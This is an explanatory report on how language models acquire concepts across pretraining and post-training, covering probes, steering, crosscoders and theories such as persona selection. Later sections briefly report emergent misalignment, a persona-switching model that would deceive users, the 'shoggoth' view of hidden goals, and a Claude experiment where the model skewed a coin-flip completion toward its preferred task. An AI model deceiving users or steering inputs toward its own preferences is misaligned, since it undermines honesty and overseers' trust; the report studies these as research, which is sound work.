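# How instruction-following language models acquire their concepts from training

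## Background: instructions, concepts and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. An instruction-following model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large language model trained further to answer requests. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model. All later training that turns the base model into an assistant is called post-training. A base model and the assistant built from it can draw on much the same facts, but they behave very differently. Much of the research on this difference is about concepts, such as the distinctions an assistant relies on between a request and a statement, or between a true claim and a false one. Researchers want to know which of these concepts come from pretraining and which from post-training.

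*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" to explain what tuning has to change. A tuned model replies with a recipe. A base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake" and more requests, because on many web pages such a line appears in a list of similar ones. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the same behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were "text on a random webpage".

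A base model can fail to answer a question even when it has learned the answer. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in Internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model could already supply the name, and post-training changed what came after it.

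### Pretraining and its loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in SmolLM3, a small open model). At each position the network assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy, over an enormous body of text:

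$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1/100. To produce text, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

The pretraining objective has no term for requests, speakers or truth. If a pretrained network encodes any of these, it does so because the distinction helped it predict what people wrote next. Recognizing a request would often help, since a request for a recipe on a cooking forum is likely to be followed by one. But the same words also appear in many other documents, where a recipe may not follow.

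### From base model to assistant

Post-training starts by fixing a format for conversations. A chat template wraps every message in special tokens that mark where it begins and ends and whether it belongs to the system (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user or the assistant. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker. The assistant is therefore still continuing a document, which is now laid out as a transcript. The English words in the markers seem to matter little. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B" in one of their tuning experiments and reached the same conclusions.

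Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses. For $k$ pairs of an instruction $x_i$ and a response $y_i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

This is the same next-token loss with the instruction masked, so the instruction's tokens influence the predictions but only the response counts towards the loss. SFT also uses a lower learning rate than pretraining. Lambert gives the peak learning rate of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, as $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT. Pairing instructions with responses matters less than the formula suggests, since both Hewitt's group and *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) obtained instruction-following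 by training on responses alone.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$). It compares the model with a frozen reference copy $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

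The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the rejected response's probability falling further. DPO therefore teaches the model the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which depends on where the pairs come from. For Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, so the training signal is the difference between a large model's writing and a small model's.

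In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer gives each a reward, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the version that made the method famous. Human labelers ranked outputs, a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings, and its score served as the reward. The labelers preferred outputs from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In a newer variant, RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing it with the known answer to a mathematics problem. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the settings of such a run on OLMo 2 1B. In that run, the update weights each response by how its score compares with those of other responses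 to the same prompt, and a small penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Unlike SFT, which supplies the responses to learn from, RL can only reward responses that the model already produces.

In practice, developers apply these methods in sequence. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists three stages for the base model: pretraining, mid-training (a shorter run on selected data) and an extension to longer texts. To produce the instruction-following version, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers then applied SFT on worked-out reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and finally RL with verifiable rewards. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens, the two later base stages at 150 billion and all of post-training at 45 billion, less than one percent of the total. Token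 counts somewhat understate post-training's share of the computation, because RL uses much of its computation to generate responses. Lambert estimates that RL took about 5% of the computation behind DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of early 2025, and reports that the scale of post-training has grown dramatically since. In several recipes of 2026, developers train specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to match them all.

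The distinction between base models and assistants has also become less clear. Hewitt and colleagues point out that developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, so they ran their experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included any, as well as on Llama 2. Without such a precaution, finding that a base model "already" has a concept may only show that its developers began teaching the concept before post-training officially started.

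### Three tests for a concept

In this report, a concept is a distinction that a model encodes across many wordings and uses to produce its output. A model with the concept of a recipe request would encode something in common for "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", "How do I make tiramisu?" and the same question in Italian, and this shared element would affect what it writes. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. Having a concept does not guarantee a particular disposition. For example, a model may encode the difference between harmful and harmless requests but comply with both.

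The easiest test to pass is whether someone can read the property from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while making a prediction. The usual tool is a simple classifier called a probe. A researcher records the activations $h$ for many labelled prompts, fits weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent, and then checks the probe on new prompts. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited each probe to $k$ neurons, and with $k=1$ they found individual neurons highly relevant to a particular feature of the input.

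A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which probes, and several more elaborate methods, gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Its title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show responses to photographs of people under the standard statistics of the time. A random network has learned nothing, but it still passes forward traces of the input words, which a probe can detect. It is therefore sensible to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network as a control, and to test the probe on wordings absent from the probe's training set.

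A harder test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another. If activations from "Give me a poem about tiramisu" made the model write verse when copied into the recipe run, they would have carried information about the kind of text requested. Steering instead adds a chosen vector to the activations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention on how Claude represents the language of a Spanish passage. Afterwards Claude answered "Victor Hugo" to a question that depended on the language, but still continued the passage in good Spanish. The intervention had changed the representation used for explicit answers but not the one used for fluent writing. Such a causal result holds for the use the experimenter tested, but the model may use the same information for other purposes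 through other parts of the network.

The most demanding kind of evidence shows that the concept governs behaviour in situations unlike those of training. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 571 poems, each paired with an instruction of the form "Write a poem called X". The rules "respond with a poem" and "do what the instruction asks" fit these data equally well. When asked for a recipe, the models wrote one, following the broader rule even though nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured it. Such an experiment does not show where in the network the rule resides, so the strongest cases combine it with the other two kinds of evidence.

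### Directions, features and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Layer $l$ reads the vector $h_l$, computes an update $\Delta_l$ and adds it back, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l + \Delta_l$. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the next-token probabilities. Probes commonly read from the residual stream, and steering adds to it.

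According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in the space of such vectors. If $v$ is the direction for "this is a request", the product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the current activity marks the text as a request, and replacing $h$ by $h + \alpha v$ should make the model treat the text more like a request. The hypothesis would explain why crude tools such as linear probes and added vectors work as often as they do. It does not imply that individual coordinates of the stream are meaningful, and in theory they should have no special significance. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they do, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that updates the parameters.

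A space of a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a model of all human text presumably needs more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network uses more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) presents superposition as one possible cause of polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond in several unrelated contexts. A neuron here is one hidden unit inside a layer, with a single number as its activation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire and bread seems to be present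 as well, so the scheme works only while few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder exploits that scarcity to undo the packing. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

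The first term of the loss penalizes error in the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, pushes most of the entries in $f$ to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the learned directions, or features, and people or other models name them from the texts on which they are active. A crosscoder does this for several models, or for several checkpoints (saved copies) of one model. It fits a single list of features and gives each feature a separate direction in every model. A feature whose direction is long in the assistant but has near zero length in the base model may be one that post-training added.

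In late 2026 a dispute broke out over whether anyone needs these dictionaries. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. In November, another Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*,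 on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Others were unconvinced. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, even as their share of the total falls. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questioned the choice of prompts behind such findings.

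The three tests work whichever side is right, because probes and steering vectors use directions, whether those belong to single neurons, dictionary entries or neither. The dispute matters more for claims that a concept is new. A crosscoder can suggest that post-training created a feature, but the feature is partly a product of the fit, and a larger dictionary or a different penalty might have divided the same activity differently. Neurons need no fitting and keep their place in the network through fine-tuning, so researchers can compare them directly before and after, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) do in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. However, Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A concept spread out in that way could shift during fine-tuning without a striking change in any one neuron. In their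 trials, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A claim that post-training added a concept is therefore safest when it holds for both neurons and crosscoder features.

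## Theories of what each stage of training teaches

The usual explanation for why predicting text should produce concepts is that text has hidden causes. What someone writes next depends on facts that may not appear in the text, such as who the writer is and how reliable they are, and a network that infers these facts will predict better.

### Why text prediction should produce concepts

A writer's truthfulness is one such hidden cause. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore assign a higher probability to the second.

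They calculated the benefit for an artificial language in which every text makes two factual claims. With probability $\rho$ both claims are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the set of possible answers is very large, keeping track of whether a text is truthful lowers the loss on the second claim by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This comes to 0.69 when half of the texts are truthful and 0.056 when 99% are. Even at 99%, small transformers first memorized the facts and later developed a direction that separated true texts from false ones. In the simplest version, the network adds the answer it has memorized and subtracts the answer it reads. When the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector, which a normalization step turns into a more confident prediction.

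In this language, the "true" answer is the one that most often accompanies a subject. The experiment explains how a network could learn to encode agreement with its training data, which for real text is only roughly the same as truth. The evidence that real falsehoods cluster is also weak. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label may only mean that the article reports an event as not having happened.

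A network may also encode more than the next token requires. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who has seen nothing gives 0 and 1 equal odds. So does an observer who has just seen 0 followed by 1 and knows that the random digit is next. They agree about the next digit and disagree about the ones after it. A belief state is a probability distribution $\eta$ over the hidden states of such a process, and an ideal observer updates it after each token $x$:

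$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the result sum to one.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-token predictions. Linear regression recovered the belief states from the activations. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The regression worked on all layers together but not on the last layer alone, where distinctions that do not affect the next token can disappear. By analogy, a language model might encode that a text is a recipe even where the next word would be equally likely in a novel.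 This analogy is only suggestive, because nobody knows the hidden states behind web text.

### Why concepts should be directions

A network could in principle encode a concept in any form that its later layers can decode. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why training favours directions. Both concern the last step of a language model, in which a vector $f(x)$ for the context and a vector $g(y)$ for each token determine the probabilities: $p(y \mid x) \propto \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. In their model of language, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some yes-or-no concepts, such as royalty, and leaves gender open. The choice between the two words then depends on

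$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})\big)$$

If the odds of female to male don't depend on the other concepts, the expression must have the same value for "woman" and "man" as for "queen" and "king". The two differences between word vectors therefore agree along every direction that contexts of this kind use, and their shared part is a gender direction.

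Real text does not meet this condition, since the balance of men and women differs between rulers and nurses, for example. The other reason does not depend on this condition and comes from gradient descent. When the context settles gender, the probability of the wrong word should approach zero, which requires the product of $f(x)$ and the difference between the two words' vectors to keep growing. For a simplified part of the training problem, Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent turns the differences for all such pairs towards one direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between a concept's directions was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In Llama 2, they found the alignment between contexts and words that the theory predicts, but it was weaker.

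Their proofs assume that the next token reveals the value of every concept, which is plainly false of ordinary words. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relax this assumption and derive

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

where each $c_i$ is one possible combination of concepts. If the context vector is a linear function of these log-probabilities, it is no surprise that linear probes work. However, the approximation becomes good only as the context and the next token together come close to settling the concepts. The theory is therefore on firmest ground for concepts that show in the words.

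Two networks can make identical predictions and still differ internally. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proved that, under suitable conditions, if one network has certain linear properties, so does every network with the same next-token distribution. These properties would then follow from what a network predicts rather than from the accidents of one training run. An assistant and its base model make different predictions, so the theorem does not guarantee that a direction in the base model's representations survives post-training.

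Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the guarantees of Jiang's group cover only the last layer, although several studies find that probes and steering work best in the middle layers. They also list encodings that are not single directions, such as a circle for the days of the week. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks a concept. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a factual relation very probably has a good linear encoding once its subjects and objects appear together often enough,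 even early in pretraining.

### Three accounts of post-training

The elicitation account holds that post-training teaches a model little that is new and instead makes it more likely to do what the base model could already do. The best-known form of this account is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that a model learns what it knows during pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. Tests of the hypothesis usually measure how few examples, or how short a prompt, can turn a base model into something like an assistant.

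Critics and supporters have often meant different things by "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* bases its definition on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes this program drastically shorter for many tasks. Prompts, small datasets and small changes to the weights are all ways of finding short programs. This makes the hypothesis measurable but also changes its subject, because a short program could still make the model use its concepts in a new way.

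According to the re-routing account, post-training keeps existing representations but changes how they affect the model's output. Laubrock defends a version of this account that separates what a model encodes about a text from how it uses that encoding to answer. In every base model Laubrock tested, probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements contained a negation. Several of these models still judged the negated statements badly when asked, and post-training corrected their answers. When the models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers less accurate on average, although probes could still find the information. The elicitation account explains the improvement more easily than the decline. The re-routing account doesn't fit exactly either, since Laubrock found that post-training also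 changed the encoding in several cases.

According to the new-learning account, post-training adds concepts or abilities that the base model lacked. The best candidates are specialized skills. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites work by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. It also cites contrary evidence from Guo and colleagues, whose models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data.

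The accounts lead to different expectations for the main methods of testing them:

| Method | Elicitation | Re-routing | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Succeed on the base model, which also acts on the concept when the prompt is right | Succeed on the base model, although its answers ignore or misuse the concept | Fail on the base model and succeed on the assistant |
| Patching base-model activations into the assistant | Behaviour survives if the base model had a suitable prompt | Behaviour survives where the model encodes the text and reverts where it forms the answer | Behaviour breaks wherever it depends on the new concept |
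| Tuning on little data | A few examples are enough, and what they teach is mostly format | A few examples are enough, and their labels decide what the concept will drive | A few examples are not enough, and ability grows with training |

Elicitation and re-routing are hard to tell apart because both imply that a probe will find the concept in the base model. They differ on whether some prompt would get the base model to use the concept, and a researcher who fails to find such a prompt may not have looked hard enough. Claims of new learning that rest on a failed probe have the same weakness, because a different probe might have found the concept. Different accounts can also be right about different concepts in the same model.

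### What reward training can reach

A short calculation explains much of the appeal of the elicitation account. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt $x$, training then seeks the distribution $\pi$ over responses that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

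The sum after $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. With this in place of the reward, the objective becomes

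$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response's probability scaled by $e^{r/\beta}$. The DPO loss comes from the same rearrangement, and $\log Z(x)$ cancels because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

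Suppose that a base model gives a helpful answer 2% of the time, that this answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and that $\beta = 0.2$. Training multiplies the helpful answer's weight by $e^{1/\beta} = e^5 \approx 148$, which raises it from 0.02 to 2.97. The weight of everything else stays at 0.98, so the helpful answer's new probability is $2.97/3.95$, or about 75%. A second answer that earns the same reward but starts at a probability of $10^{-12}$ ends at only about $4\times10^{-11}$, because training doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards. This kind of training can therefore make good answers that the model already gives much more common, while good answers that it practically never gives remain extremely rare.

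The formula describes the end point of ideal training. The limit is even stricter in a real, finite run, which would have to sample around a trillion responses to produce the rare answer once. But developers can loosen the limit by rewarding partly correct responses, which can make those common and fully correct ones less rare. They can also replace the reference model with the newly trained one and start again. If only the answer with probability $10^{-12}$ earned a reward, six ideal rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ would raise its probability to about 91%.

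More importantly, the formula omits the fact that all prompts share the weights that training changes. It treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict how reward on one prompt will affect the answer to another. It also does not determine how the network changes internally. A model could reach $\pi^*$ by re-routing old representations or by forming new ones, with the same output probabilities either way.

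### The persona selection model

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In a February 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Marks and colleagues apply a similar idea to characters. To continue a story or a forum thread well, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want and know. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and a base model continues with David giving a lukewarm one. Pretraining thus teaches a model to simulate many personas, and the model's predictions reflect a probability distribution over them.

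According to the persona selection model, post-training updates this distribution for one character, the Assistant. A training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$ favours the personas that would have given that response:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y) \propto P(\text{persona})\; p(y \mid x,\text{persona})$$

If a persona starts at a probability of 1% and is ten times as likely as the others to give each of the training responses, one example raises its probability to 9%, two to 50% and three to 91%. Such updating could explain why narrow training sometimes changes behaviour broadly, as in emergent misalignment, where a model trained to write insecure code also behaves maliciously in other contexts. To predict an assistant's behaviour, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what the Assistant would do, given the traits the model has learned to attribute to it.

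They claim no originality for the idea and list forerunners from 2022 onwards, including Andreas, Shanahan and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist. They also accept that the Assistant can vary with context and that post-training can teach it new skills, such as Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, which no character in the pretraining data knew. These qualifications make the model more plausible but also harder to refute.

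Evidence about representations supports part of the model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion do as well on base models as on their tuned versions, and counts this in the model's favour. The result shows that the encoding predates post-training, which the re-routing account also predicts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) complicates the model by reporting that tuned models represent the Assistant as distinct from other personas, so it may be more than one character among many. However, Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found the main axis of this separation in base models too, where it seems to mark helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones formed in post-training, in which case current methods would make reuse look more common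 than it is.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how exhaustive the model is, meaning whether someone who fully understood the Assistant could still be surprised by the system. On one extreme view, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. Between these extremes, the network might have a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a liar, or it might switch, on this topic only, to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though no persona was lying.

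One of their experiments counts against the purest operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the Assistant prefers and a harmful one. In one version, the model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two results nearly equal odds. Post-training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's own turn. The Assistant's traits may have spread to the rest of the transcript, but a network with its own preferences could behave the same way.

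In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that persona selection explains known results too easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had left a model benign, supporters could have cited that as persona selection too. A co-author replied that the vulnerabilities in the training data looked too deliberate for ordinary carelessness, and that the relevant evidence is the increase in malice over the original model. This is a reasonable defence of the one case, but the general objection will stand until persona selection yields surprising predictions that later experiments confirm.

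Another reader doubted that the distinction between the Assistant and the network would hold under much more reinforcement learning, which might distort the persona until it resembled nothing in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues likewise expect that more post-training will give agency outside any persona more opportunity to develop. But their impression was that the persona account had not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

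## Observations of concepts forming during pretraining

The theories of pretraining explain why a network should form concepts, but not when it forms them or in what order. Researchers study the timing and order with checkpoints that developers save during training. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints from a run of 143,000 steps (updates to the parameters), and each step covers about 2 million tokens.

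### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Sparse autoencoders fitted separately to each checkpoint produce separate lists of features in different orders, and matching features between lists is error-prone. A crosscoder fits a single list to all the checkpoints at once, so each feature keeps the same number throughout. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), which they described as a preliminary note. Ge, Shu and colleagues adapted them to pretraining checkpoints in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

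Every checkpoint $c$ first processes the same text. At a given token, such as "teachers" in "The teachers near the desk", each checkpoint produces its own activation vector $h^{(c)}$. The crosscoder combines these vectors into one shared code $f$, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint uses the code to reconstruct that checkpoint's vector:

$$f = \phi\Big(\sum_c W_e^{(c)} h^{(c)} + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^{(c)} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(c)} + b^{(c)}$$

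The function $\phi$ sets weak entries of the code to zero. The number $f_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is on this token and has no checkpoint label, while the feature's direction $d_i^{(c)}$ can differ from one checkpoint to the next. The crosscoder learns by minimizing

$$\text{loss} = \sum_c \lVert h^{(c)} - \hat{h}^{(c)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i\, \lVert d_i^{(c)} \rVert\big)$$

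As in a sparse autoencoder, one part of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors and the other penalizes the use of features. Here the penalty $\Omega$ for using a feature increases with the length of the vector that the feature contributes.

Suppose that a model starts to represent plural nouns at step 2,000. Because the checkpoints share one code, the entry for plural nouns is active on "teachers" at every checkpoint. In the decoder for step 256, a plural vector would worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks it almost to zero. In the decoder for step 4,000, the vector improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty, so it stays long. The vector's length, or norm, $\lVert d_i^{(c)} \rVert$ therefore indicates how strongly checkpoint $c$ represents the feature. The penalty has to include the norm because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the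 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i^{(c)}$.

Ge and colleagues checked this reasoning by training probes, for each feature in a small crosscoder, to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. Probe error was lower at checkpoints where the feature's direction had a larger norm, with an average correlation of −0.867, which supports using the norm to measure a feature's strength. However, the labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the check cannot show that its features are the units the network really uses.

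### When features appear

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features, such as detectors for particular tokens, existed in the random network before any training. These dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form near step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Feature directions also turned sharply at this point, to nearly right angles with their earlier directions, and rotated slowly after that. Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

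In the larger model, simple rules identified three familiar types of feature. Previous-token features, which respond to the word just before, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence starts to repeat and help predict that it will continue as it did the first time, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did context features, which stay active throughout a certain kind of text. It makes sense that previous-token features arose before induction features, because recognizing a repeated pair of words requires information about which word came before.

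The evidence that features in general become more complex is weaker. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the ten passages that activated each feature most. The correlation between a feature's rating and the training step at which it peaked was only $r = 0.309$, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. A model's rating based on ten passages is also a rough measure of complexity, and it can miss what a feature does when it activates more weakly.

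### Two phases of pretraining

From these observations, Ge and colleagues infer two phases. In the first, statistical learning, the network learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They compared the model's predictions with the true frequencies of single tokens and of pairs. Both gaps closed early, while the loss approached the lowest value attainable from those frequencies alone. In the second phase, feature learning, the network reduces the loss further by forming sparse features in superposition. To measure how crowded the features are, they calculated how much of a dimension each one has to itself:

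$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and two equally long features that point the same way score 1/2 each. Around the turning point, the total score fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the network compressed its initial features to make room for new ones.

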